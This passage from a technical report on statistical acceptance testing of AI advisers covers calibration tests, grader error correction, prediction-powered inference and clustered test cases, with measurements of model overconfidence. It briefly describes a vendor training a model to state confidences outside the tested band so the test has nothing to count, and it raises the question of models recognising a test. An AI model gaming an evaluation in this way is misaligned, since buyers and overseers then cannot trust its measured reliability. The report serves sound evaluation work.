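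More data cannot fully solve this. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that no method can reliably estimate the true calibration error without assumptions. If a model's confidence can take any value in some range around 50%, every estimator has some case where its average estimate of the squared calibration error is off by at least 0.125, however many answers the tester collects. This is because accuracy might jump up and down between confidences too close together to tell apart with any sample.

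Language models often state round numbers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to predict lifespans and state their confidence. About 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were round numbers, as were 61% of those from reasoning models. The ministry can also require the adviser to choose from a short list, such as 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%. Each value is then its own band, so errors at different stated confidences can't cancel.

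*V-ECE* (2026) describes an estimator intended to remove the upward bias. It learns the relation between confidence and accuracy from some answers and computes the score on others. A poor fit can then only lower the expected score, so the error favours the vendor instead of the buyer.

### Counting wrong answers in one band

The simplest sound alternative is for the ministry to go back to counting, using only the answers given at 90% confidence and treating each wrong one as a defect. A calibrated model gets 10% of them wrong, so the AQL is 10%. If the ministry considers 20% unacceptable and both parties each accept a 10% risk, the smallest plan is the one from Truett's example, which allows 12 wrong answers out of 86. The binomial formula gives the plan's OC curve.

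| True share of wrong answers at 90% confidence | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 91.4% |
| 15% | 46.6% |
| 20% | 9.9% |
| 25% | about 1% |

If the adviser gives a fifth of its answers at 90% confidence, the ministry needs to ask about 430 questions to get 86 such answers on average, or about 500 to be 95% sure of getting enough. Experts have to mark only those 86. Testers should use the first 86 in the order the questions were drawn, so that nobody can choose which answers count.

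*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that random sampling within confidence bands gives valid estimates even if the confidences are badly miscalibrated, because the bands only group the answers. To estimate a model's accuracy over all its answers, a tester weights each band's result by the band's size. In the paper's simulations with 200 marked answers, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when the number marked in each band was proportional to its size, and 4.6 points when every band got the same number. Equal numbers did worse because most answers fell in a few bands, so too much of the marking went to bands with few answers.

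The confidence band has to be narrow, or the AQL will be wrong. If "90%" covers everything from 85% to 95%, and a perfectly calibrated model's answers in that range have an average confidence of 87%, then 13% of those answers are wrong and the model fails the test about a third of the time. The short list of permitted values also avoids this problem.

A stricter ministry could lower the RQL to 15%, but the test would then need roughly 290 answers in the band and about 1,450 questions. The test detects only overconfidence, so a model that is right every time it states 90% confidence would pass even though it is underconfident.

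### Presuming that the model is calibrated

Statisticians usually test calibration by taking perfect calibration as the null hypothesis. They compute the probability that a perfectly calibrated model would score at least as badly as the tested model did, and reject the hypothesis if that probability is below some level, often 5%. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a test of this kind. The test subtracts an estimate of chance's contribution from the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, so that a perfectly calibrated model scores zero on average.

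Lee and colleagues worked out how the smallest miscalibration that a test can reliably detect depends on the number of answers, n. When each answer is simply right or wrong, it shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s/(4s + 1))

where s measures how smoothly accuracy changes with stated confidence. If s is 1, meaning that a small change in confidence can bring only a proportionally small change in accuracy, the expression becomes n^(−2/5). Halving the detectable error then takes about 5.7 times as many answers. No test can improve on this rate, but the formula leaves out a constant, so a buyer can't use it alone to find a sample size. The best number of bands grows with n, from about 12 for 500 answers to about 39 for 10,000. Since s is usually unknown, a second version of the test tries 2, 4, 8 and more bands and tightens the threshold to allow for the repeated attempts.

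On a standard set of images, the test rejected one classifier with a measured calibration error of 0.62% but did not reject another with 1.13%. The result depends on how the errors are arranged as well as on their average size.

Later work uses no bands. Chatterjee and Barber sort the answers by stated confidence, compute Y − Z for each, multiply each value by the next one in the order, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, the products average zero. If it is overconfident, neighbouring values both tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. In principle this detects any kind of miscalibration, including the kind that cancels out within a band.

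Testing for many kinds of miscalibration at once takes more answers than testing for one. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is close to 90%. With a 10% false alarm rate, the version of the broader test that is valid at any sample size would need about 1,340 answers to have a 50% chance of detecting the problem. The count in one confidence band, which tests only for this problem, has a 90% chance of detecting it with 86 answers.

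Used as acceptance rules, all these tests pass a model when the evidence against it is weak, so a vendor could pass by asking very few questions. Lee and colleagues say that failing to reject the hypothesis does not mean accepting that the model is calibrated, although their table of results uses the word "accept". Large samples create the opposite problem. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a big enough sample will always lead to rejection, because no real model is perfectly calibrated. With 10,000 answers at 90% confidence, a model that is right 89% of the time would fail a test at the 5% level about 95% of the time, although an error that small hardly matters to an officer.

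The remedy is to reverse the presumption, as defence testers do. The vendor then has to disprove the null hypothesis that the error is at least as large as an agreed margin. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority* test, and *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) extends it to margins that depend on the data. The table compares the two presumptions for answers given at 90% confidence. Each test allows a 10% error rate. The margin is ten points, so the vendor must show that fewer than 20% of the answers are wrong.

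| Answers at 90% confidence | Wrong answers allowed if the tester presumes calibration | Chance that a model wrong 20% of the time passes | Wrong answers allowed if the vendor must prove it | Chance that a calibrated model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 68% | cannot pass | 0% |
| 20 | 4 | 63% | 1 | 39% |
| 40 | 6 | 29% | 4 | 63% |
| 86 | 12 | 10% | 12 | 91% |

If the vendor has the burden of proof, a small test hurts the vendor and gives it a reason to pay for a larger one. Even ten correct answers out of ten would not meet that burden, because a model that is wrong 20% of the time has a 10.7% chance of getting all ten right. The plan uses 86 answers because the two rules coincide at that number.

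A vendor could also show that the whole calibration score is within the margin by giving a confidence interval whose upper end is below it. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) constructs such an interval. If accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, the number of bands has to be much larger than the fourth root of the number of answers, n, and much smaller than n, so 10,000 answers would need well over ten bands. Lee and colleagues have a version of their test that tolerates some miscalibration, but the tolerated amount shrinks as n grows, so it can't serve as a fixed margin in a contract.

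### Measuring a quantity instead of counting defects

For items that can be measured, such as shafts, a *variables plan* accepts the lot if the average diameter plus k standard deviations is below the upper limit. If diameters follow a normal distribution with a known spread, the number of shafts needed is

n = ((z_alpha + z_beta) / (z_AQL − z_RQL))²

where z_x is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability x. For quality levels of 10% and 20% and risks of 10%, this gives 34 shafts, or about 53 if the inspector has to estimate the spread from the sample. Counting defective shafts would take 86.

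The obvious measure of calibration is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model minimises its expected score by stating its true chance of being right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the score to compare 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875 on average. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than guessing.

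The Brier score reduces the number of questions needed by using answers at every confidence level. Within a single band it offers no reduction, because the average score depends only on the share of wrong answers. At 90% confidence, for example, a right answer always scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. Suppose the ministry considers an average of 0.10 good and 0.15 unacceptable, and the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.25. Then about 165 questions are enough to hold both risks to 10%, compared with 430 for the band test.

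That figure assumes that the ministry knows the standard deviation and that the average score is close to normally distributed. The second assumption is unreliable in small samples, because most answers score near zero and a few score very high. A buyer who assumes only that each score lies between 0 and 1 can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average differs from its expected value by a given amount. The test would then need about 1,840 questions.

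The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration. If r is the true share of right answers at a given confidence, the expected score is

average of (r − p)² + average of r(1 − r)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures miscalibration. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% scores 0.16, while one that is right just as often but always states 90% scores 0.17. Telling them apart with risks of 10% would take about 5,150 answers from each. A ceiling on the Brier score is therefore a poor test of overconfidence, but it makes sense if the ministry wants accuracy and calibration together and doesn't mind trading one for the other.

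The average of p − y, without the square, is better for that purpose. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call it the calibration gap, and it is positive for an overconfident model. If the average stated confidence is 80%, about 120 questions are enough to distinguish a gap of zero from one of ten points. However, overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Michael and colleagues found models overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern long known in people. In the hardest version of the lifespan task, models were 34.2% confident on average in predictions that had a 9.6% chance of being right.

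### How overconfident recent models are

Recent measurements suggest that the ministry should expect overconfidence, though its size varies enormously with the model and the task.

| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | Factual questions | 98.8% | about 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Financial documents | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, answers at 90–100% only | Financial documents | 94.5% | 94.8% |
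| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures in mathematics | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Average of 11 models | Six sets of questions | 88% | 79% |

The first row comes from *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026), an audit of the small on-device model that Apple offers to app developers. The model's ECE was 0.701, against 0.542 to 0.646 for three other small models, and 67.9% of its factual answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. Its confidence also didn't indicate which answers were right. Its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (with ties counting half), was 0.47, where a useless signal scores 0.5.

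Pandey and colleagues also tested whether users could spot wrong answers from other visible features. They trained two classifiers on 15 of these, such as length and hedging, and set 0.60 as the lowest AUROC that would be of practical use. The upper confidence limits for both classifiers fell below 0.60. Because the test used a margin, this is evidence that the features help too little to be of practical use, whereas merely failing to find a difference would not have been. Asking the model each question five times and withholding inconsistent answers cut confident errors from 57.3% to 4.9%, but left only 28.2% of questions answered.

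Larger models are better calibrated than small ones, but few are well calibrated. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, and all eight were overconfident on average. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, had an ECE of 0.108, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 percentage points. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports gaps of 60 to 78 points for small models.

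Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a folder of financial documents and asked questions that required combining several of them. When the folder held only relevant documents, all 123 of GPT-5.6-sol's answers had a confidence of 90% or more. Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in that band, but only 13 of its 20 answers at 80–89% confidence were right, so good calibration in one band doesn't guarantee good calibration in the next. The 123 answers come from 41 questions asked three times each, so they are weaker evidence than answers to 123 separate questions. Sánchez also found that the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, which exaggerates the overconfidence.

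The mathematics result is the most extreme for a leading model. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Of the 87 that turned out to be suitable, it settled nine, while its estimates implied about 54. The ECE was 0.513. Small-sample bias explains little of this error, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have scored about 0.08 by chance with so few conjectures in each band. Selection probably explains more, because choosing the problems with the highest estimates favours those whose estimates are too high. The estimates were still of some use for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 23.5% of those to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 7.1% of the others.

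### Passing without being useful

Even a sound calibration test can pass a model whose confidence is useless. Suppose an adviser is right on 98% of routine supply questions and 50% of questions about enemy positions, which make up a sixth of the total, so it is right 90% of the time overall. If it attaches "90% confident" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated and passes the band test as often as any other calibrated model. But an officer asking about enemy positions would trust answers that are right only half the time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model can get a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it does.

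To block this, the contract should also require the vendor to show that the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, for instance with an AUROC above 0.7. A constant confidence gives exactly 0.5. If the same adviser stated 98% for supply questions and 50% for enemy positions, its AUROC would be about 0.87. The ministry needs both requirements, because ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's confidences ranked the conjectures fairly well but were far too high.

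A model's answers can also fall outside the tested band. If the contract tests answers given at 90% confidence, a vendor might train the adviser to state 80% or 99% instead, or to leave the number out. This can also happen without any intent to cheat. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence in Sánchez's test was 98.5%, so less than a third of its answers can have been at 95% or below, and a test at 90% might have almost no answers to count.

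The contract should therefore limit the number of questions to, say, 600, and fail a model that has not given 86 answers in the band by that point. A model that gives a fifth of its answers in the band would almost never fall short of 86. The contract should also require a readable confidence figure with every answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored refusals and unreadable responses as random guesses at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would have made models that refused the hardest questions look better. The ministry could count such responses as wrong answers in the tested band.

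A quota would be unfair to a model that really is 99% sure of most things, so the parties should choose the band after a trial run on separate questions. For answers given at 98% confidence, with an AQL of 2%, an RQL of 10%, and producer's and consumer's risks of 10% each, the plan is to test 52 answers and allow up to two wrong ones. A model that is wrong as often as GPT-5.6-sol was in Sánchez's test would pass about once in 250 attempts.

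## Correcting for imperfect graders and related test cases

The 390-question plan assumes a perfect grader and independent responses. Grading errors change the defect rate that the test measures. Related test cases don't change that rate on average, but they measure it less precisely than the same number of independent cases would.

### How grading errors shift both risks

Two rates describe a grader. The *true positive rate*, or TPR, is the share of dishonest responses that it flags. The *false positive rate*, or FPR, is the share of honest responses that it flags by mistake. If a model's true dishonesty rate is p, the grader flags a share of its responses equal to

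TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

Even a grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% can make a good model fail the test. Among 1,000 responses from a model at the good rate of 1%, the grader flags nine of the ten dishonest ones and about 20 of the 990 honest ones, so more than two thirds of its flags are false alarms. The plan allows seven flags in 390 responses, and this model averages 11.

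| Grader | Flagged share, 1% model | Flagged share, 3% model | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1% | 3% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Strict (TPR 90%, FPR 2%) | 2.9% | 4.6% | 87% | 0.2% |
| Lenient (TPR 60%, FPR 0%) | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 60% |

With the strict grader, even a model that never lied would fail 52% of the time. With the lenient one, most unacceptable models pass. The vendor therefore has reason to prefer a lenient grader, and a cautious buyer a strict one, so it matters who employs the grader.

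If the parties know the grader's error rates exactly, they can design a new plan around the share of responses the grader is expected to flag. For the strict grader, the good level becomes 2.88% and the unacceptable level 4.64%, which are much harder to tell apart than 1% and 3%. A test of about 965 questions with 36 flags allowed comes within a fraction of a percentage point of both agreed risks, and about 990 questions with 37 flags allowed satisfies both. A test with the lenient grader needs only 652 questions, with seven flags allowed, although that grader misses four lies in ten. When lies are rare, false alarms weaken a test more than missed lies do, because the grader has many more honest responses to misjudge.

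The remedy that takes the least work is probably to have experts check every response that the strict grader flags. If the experts judge correctly, their checks remove the false alarms and leave only the missed lies, so the two levels become 0.9% and 2.7%. The test then needs 434 questions, with seven confirmed lies allowed, and the experts have to read only about 12 to 20 responses. The ministry still needs to know the TPR. If it is actually 84%, the consumer's risk is about 14% instead of 10%.

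### A test that allows for the grader's unknown error rates

In practice nobody knows a grader's error rates exactly. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that estimates them from a small set of human labels, then makes the test stricter to allow for the uncertainty. The procedure works as follows, where R is the unacceptable defect rate.

1. Experts label a small random sample of responses. Call the number they find dishonest n₁ and the number they find honest n₀.
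2. The automatic grader judges the same responses without seeing the experts' labels. Its TPR is the share of the n₁ dishonest responses that it flags, and its FPR is the share of the n₀ honest ones.
3. The tester calculates the share of responses that the grader should flag if the model is exactly at the unacceptable rate: t = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R.
4. The tester subtracts a safety margin from t to get the cutoff.
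5. The grader judges a much larger set of N responses, and the model passes if the share it flags is below the cutoff.

The cutoff in step 4 is

t − z × √( t(1 − t)/N + R² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − R)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

where z is 1.28 for a consumer's risk of 10% and 1.645 for 5%. The first term under the root allows for chance variation in the large set, the second for error in the estimated TPR and the third for error in the estimated FPR. With fewer human labels, the cutoff falls and the test becomes harder to pass, so most of the cost of a poorly measured grader falls on the vendor.

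Feng and colleagues prove that the consumer's risk stays at the chosen level, apart from an error that shrinks as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare. A model that lies in 1% of its responses is such a case. A random sample of 100 of its responses has a 37% chance of containing no lies, which would make the TPR impossible to estimate.

Their experiments used much higher failure rates. In simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 machine labels and an unacceptable rate of 25%, the procedure held the consumer's risk near 5%. It passed good models more often than a test on the 100 human labels alone if the grader had a high TPR and a low FPR. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison on real data. In two experiments, a language model checked smaller models' verdicts on whether online comments were toxic or hateful, and in a third, language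 models judged whether a chatbot's answers were safe. The results followed the same pattern, and the procedure again did worse with a weak grader than a test on the human labels alone.

They also compared their test with an ideal version that knows the grader's error rates. The ideal version always passed good models more often, by a margin they call the "oracle gap". Their worked examples show why the gap can be large. In four samples of 25 human labels for the same grader and task, the estimated FPR was 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. They chose these samples to show how the tests can disagree, so the spread is wider than usual. In the first sample, the overestimated FPR raised the cutoff so far that a model with a 41% error rate passed a test with a 30% limit.

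Restricting the estimates to a plausible range, for example by assuming that the TPR is at least 50%, can narrow the gap. This helps most with fewer than about 50 labels, but if the assumption is wrong, the consumer's risk may rise above its limit. A ministry that tries several graders and keeps the best one should choose it on a separate set of labels, because its results on the labels used to choose it will tend to look too good.

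### When human labels alone are better

The ministry could skip the automatic grader and have experts label a random sample themselves. Feng and colleagues show that, in large samples, adding the grader improves the test only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ R² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − R)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p) ] / ( p(1 − p) )

where p is the model's true defect rate. With an unacceptable rate of 25% and a model at 15%, a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% satisfy the condition easily. At the ministry's levels, where R is 3% and p is 1%, it is far more demanding.

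| Grader's TPR | Highest FPR at which the grader helps |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 1% |
| 95% | about 0.5% |
| 90% | none |

The strict grader, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, is not nearly good enough to reduce the number of human labels needed. Even with unlimited machine-graded responses, the ministry would need about 580 human labels to hold both risks at their agreed levels, ideally on 544 honest responses and 36 dishonest ones. Without any grader, it would need 390.

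Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by estimating the defect rate instead of testing it against a limit. Rearranging the formula for the flagged share gives an estimate that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the strict grader flags 2.88% of responses, the corrected estimate is 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small. Dividing by a difference of 0.1, for example, multiplies any error in the flagged share by ten.

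Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when this estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone. If half the responses are defective, a grader that is equally accurate on good and defective responses must be right at least 85% of the time. Under their formula, the requirement rises to 99% if only 1% are defective. They also tried seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. None gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of comparisons, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

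The case for an automatic grader is stronger if the ministry expects to test several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that estimates of a grader's TPR and FPR can in principle carry over from one model to the next. The ministry would then pay for 580 labels once instead of 390 for every model, which costs less in total once it tests a second model. The saving depends on the grader making errors at the same rate on every vendor's model, which is doubtful if one model lies more subtly than the others. Any error in the estimates would also affect every result. For example, an FPR estimate that is too low would count against every vendor.

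### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, combines human and machine labels without estimating the grader's TPR or FPR. The tester starts with the defect rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = human defect rate + w × (flagged share in the large set − flagged share in the human-labelled sample)

Suppose experts find that 2% of 500 responses are dishonest. The grader flags 3.8% of the same 500 but only 3.2% of another 10,000. This suggests that the 500 happened to contain more dishonest responses than usual, so with a weight w of 1 the estimate falls from 2% to 1.4%.

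The original method always uses a weight of 1. For a 1% model and the strict grader, this would give an estimate with twice the variance of the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best weight from the data. Here the best weight is about 0.3, which reduces the variance by about 27%. For a 3% model, the best weight is about 0.6, and the reduction is about half. A poor grader does little harm under PPI++ because the grader's weight falls towards zero.

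Feng and colleagues found that the PPI methods usually passed more good models than their own procedure, particularly with poor graders, though never more than the ideal version. They defend their procedure as a diagnostic tool because it shows what kinds of error a grader makes, which helps testers choose one. If the ministry is testing a single model with a mediocre grader, I expect PPI++ to be the better choice, but it still needs a reasonable number of human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that does not report results with fewer than 15 labels, and cites earlier work in which PPI sometimes did worse than human labels alone when labels were very scarce. The ministry would need far more than 15, since a model that gives dishonest responses 1% of the time has about an 86% chance of giving none in 15 responses.

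Lee and colleagues show that getting round this by adding known lies to the human-labelled sample biases PPI but not the Rogan–Gladen estimate. For example, if half the labelled responses are dishonest, PPI with a weight of 1 gives an estimate of 6.9% for a model whose true dishonesty rate is 1%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays correct as long as the grader catches the added lies as often as those that occur in normal use. Lies that testers provoke may be more blatant, in which case the ministry would overestimate the TPR and pass too many bad models.

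Another approach is to let the grader abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses answers whose correctness is already known to set a confidence threshold, so that the share of wrong verdicts among those the grader gives should stay below a chosen limit. If the grader's confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still too low, it leaves the case for a human. This is useful for checking facts, but when defects are rare, a low overall error rate doesn't show that the grader catches them. A grader that called every response honest would be wrong about only 1% of a good model's responses and 3% of an unacceptable one's.

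Asking the same grader many times doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when language models rated each item ten times, the ratings were so strongly correlated that ten were typically worth about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand would have been worth hardly more. Repetition averages out random variation in a grader's verdicts, but a grader that misinterprets a response once will usually do so again.

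### Test cases that resemble one another

Test cases can be correlated. A tester who needs 390 questions may write 39 templates and fill in each with ten sets of names and dates. If the adviser lies in one version of a question, it will probably lie in others, so the ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated questions.

The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. If there are n results in groups of m, and each result has variance σ², the variance of their average is

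(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor σ²/n is the variance for independent results. The term (m − 1)ρ appears because each result is correlated with the m − 1 others in its group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the factor in square brackets, called the *design effect*, to a 1965 work by Leslie Kish on surveys. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

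With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and 390 cases are worth about 205 independent ones. Kaur cautions that putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula gives only a rough answer, and recommends the *beta-binomial* model, in which the defect rate varies from group to group. Under that model, the plan with seven defects allowed has these risks:

| 390 cases | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
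|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.5% | 10% |
| 39 groups of ten, ρ = 0.1 | 10% | 19% |

Both risks roughly double. A strict or lenient grader raises one party's risk and lowers the other's, but clustering raises both, so the vendor and the buyer both benefit from avoiding it. To compensate for clustering, the ministry would need about 740 cases in groups of ten.

Writing more versions of the same templates helps less and less. As the number of versions per template (m) grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of templates divided by ρ. For 39 templates and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 390, so even a million versions would give no more information than 390 independent questions.

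Published values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models name in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. With ρ at 0.258, the 2,400 responses were worth 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, averages about 45 questions per underlying rule. Its ρ is about 0.9 and its design effect about 40, which leaves roughly 130 effective questions. For a model that gets 75% right, the margin of error widens from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, so the benchmark can't separate the three leading models, whose scores were within a point of each other.

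At the other extreme, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering had almost no effect on Chatbot Arena data, because users rarely entered the same prompt twice. The ministry can get a similar result by drawing each question separately. If it has to use templates, it needs to estimate ρ, which is hard to do from a small trial. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that pilot studies in medicine are usually too small to estimate ρ well, and that the standard corrections understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. Many AI benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources.

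A tester can correct for grading errors and account for clustering in the same analysis. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged three of the 94 others. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations. In each, they drew 82 whole papers at random with replacement, drew new values for the grader's two error rates, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The spread of the results gave a confidence interval that included uncertainty from both the sampling of papers and the grader's error rates.

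Those 164 labels would not be enough for the ministry. With three false alarms in 94, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%, while the share this grader flagged would differ by only 1.7 percentage points between a 1% model and a 3% model.

### Prompts and responses in the Claude 2 model card

When testers ask for several responses to each prompt, they also have to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model released in 2023. Anthropic tested it on 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases of a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

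However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The four cases are prompts, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which is a sign of clustering. Kaur argues that the rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses.

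For the ministry's test, even the rate per prompt would have been inconclusive, because its confidence interval includes both 1% and 3%. The contract should require the vendor to report the number of prompts and, for each prompt, the number of responses and how many were dishonest. Anyone can then calculate both rates and estimate ρ.

### A fixed benchmark or a wider population of questions

Repeated responses are still useful for some purposes. In February 2026 NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), also known as NIST AI 800-3. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The difference becomes clear if the variance formula is split in two. For Q questions asked m times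 each, the variance of the average is

ρσ²/Q + (1 − ρ)σ²/(Qm)

Some of the uncertainty in the result comes from the choice of questions, and the rest comes from the model's inconsistency on the same question. If the tester cares only about a fixed set of questions, the first source doesn't apply, and repeating those questions can make the result as precise as the tester likes. If the tester cares about the wider population of questions, the first source remains, and only adding new questions will reduce it.

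The ministry needs the generalized rate because officers will ask questions that were not in the test. Even if it knew the adviser's exact dishonesty rate on 39 test questions, it could still be badly wrong about the adviser's rate in use.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, varied reasoning tasks and knowledge in several languages. The usual method reports the average score, with a margin of error equal to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that these margins are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed set of questions. They are valid for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions, though repeated trials can narrow them. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly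 on the benchmark but not on the wider population, so a buyer who confuses the two measures could pay more for an advantage that exists only on the test.

Keller and colleagues recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower margins, but they require further assumptions. I would check those assumptions carefully before using the method on lies, which may be concentrated in a few kinds of request.

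The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two of the reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent, but their scores varied more between questions.

The same split would be useful to the ministry. Suppose two advisers each have a dishonesty rate of 1%, but one lies every time on 1% of requests and the other lies 1% of the time on every request. Asking 39 questions ten times each gives 39 independent cases for the first adviser and 390 for the second. The first adviser may also be easier to manage, because if the ministry can identify the requests that trigger the lies, it can tell officers not to rely on the adviser for those.

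## Drawing test cases from real use, and models that recognise a test

Every figure for consumer's risk so far assumes that the test questions are a random draw from the requests officers will make. The 390-question plan passes a 3% model 10% of the time, but only if 3% is the model's rate on questions like those in the test. If real requests are different, the calculation is still correct for the test questions, but it doesn't measure the ministry's risk when officers use the model.

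The operational profile, or mix of requests in use, differs from one user to another. Zhao argues that reliability therefore differs too, because two people running the same software may encounter its faults at very different rates. Suppose the adviser is dishonest in 0.5% of its answers about supplies and 6% of its answers about enemy positions. In a logistics headquarters where 95% of questions are about supplies and the rest are about enemy positions, its dishonesty rate is about 0.8%, which is better than the ministry's good level. In an intelligence cell that asks equal numbers of both, the rate is 3.25%, which is worse than the ministry's unacceptable level.

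### Hunting for faults and estimating a rate

Zhao distinguishes *debug testing*, which is done to find failures so that developers can fix them, from *acceptance testing*, which is done to estimate how often the system would fail in service. Similarly, a driving instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving.

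The number of faults that debug testing finds is a poor guide to how often a system fails. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, if an expert spends a week finding 30 ways to make the adviser lie, the vendor gets a useful list, but the ministry can't tell from it whether officers will get a lie in 1% of answers or 3%. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers try to provoke harm, score it and choose their cases.

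One set of questions can serve both purposes if the testers correct for how they chose it. Zhao mentions *importance sampling*, in which testers use failure-prone cases more often than they occur in practice and then give them less weight. Say a tenth of officers' requests are about enemy positions, and the ministry devotes half of its 390 questions to them. It finds 15 dishonest answers among those 195 and one among the other 195. The raw rate is 4.1%, which looks unacceptable. Weighting each half by its share of actual use gives

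0.1 × 15/195 + 0.9 × 1/195 = 1.2%

The single lie on another subject has nine times the weight of each lie about enemy positions. The acceptance number of seven therefore no longer applies, and the ministry would have to use a confidence interval for the weighted rate instead.

### A clean result on the wrong questions

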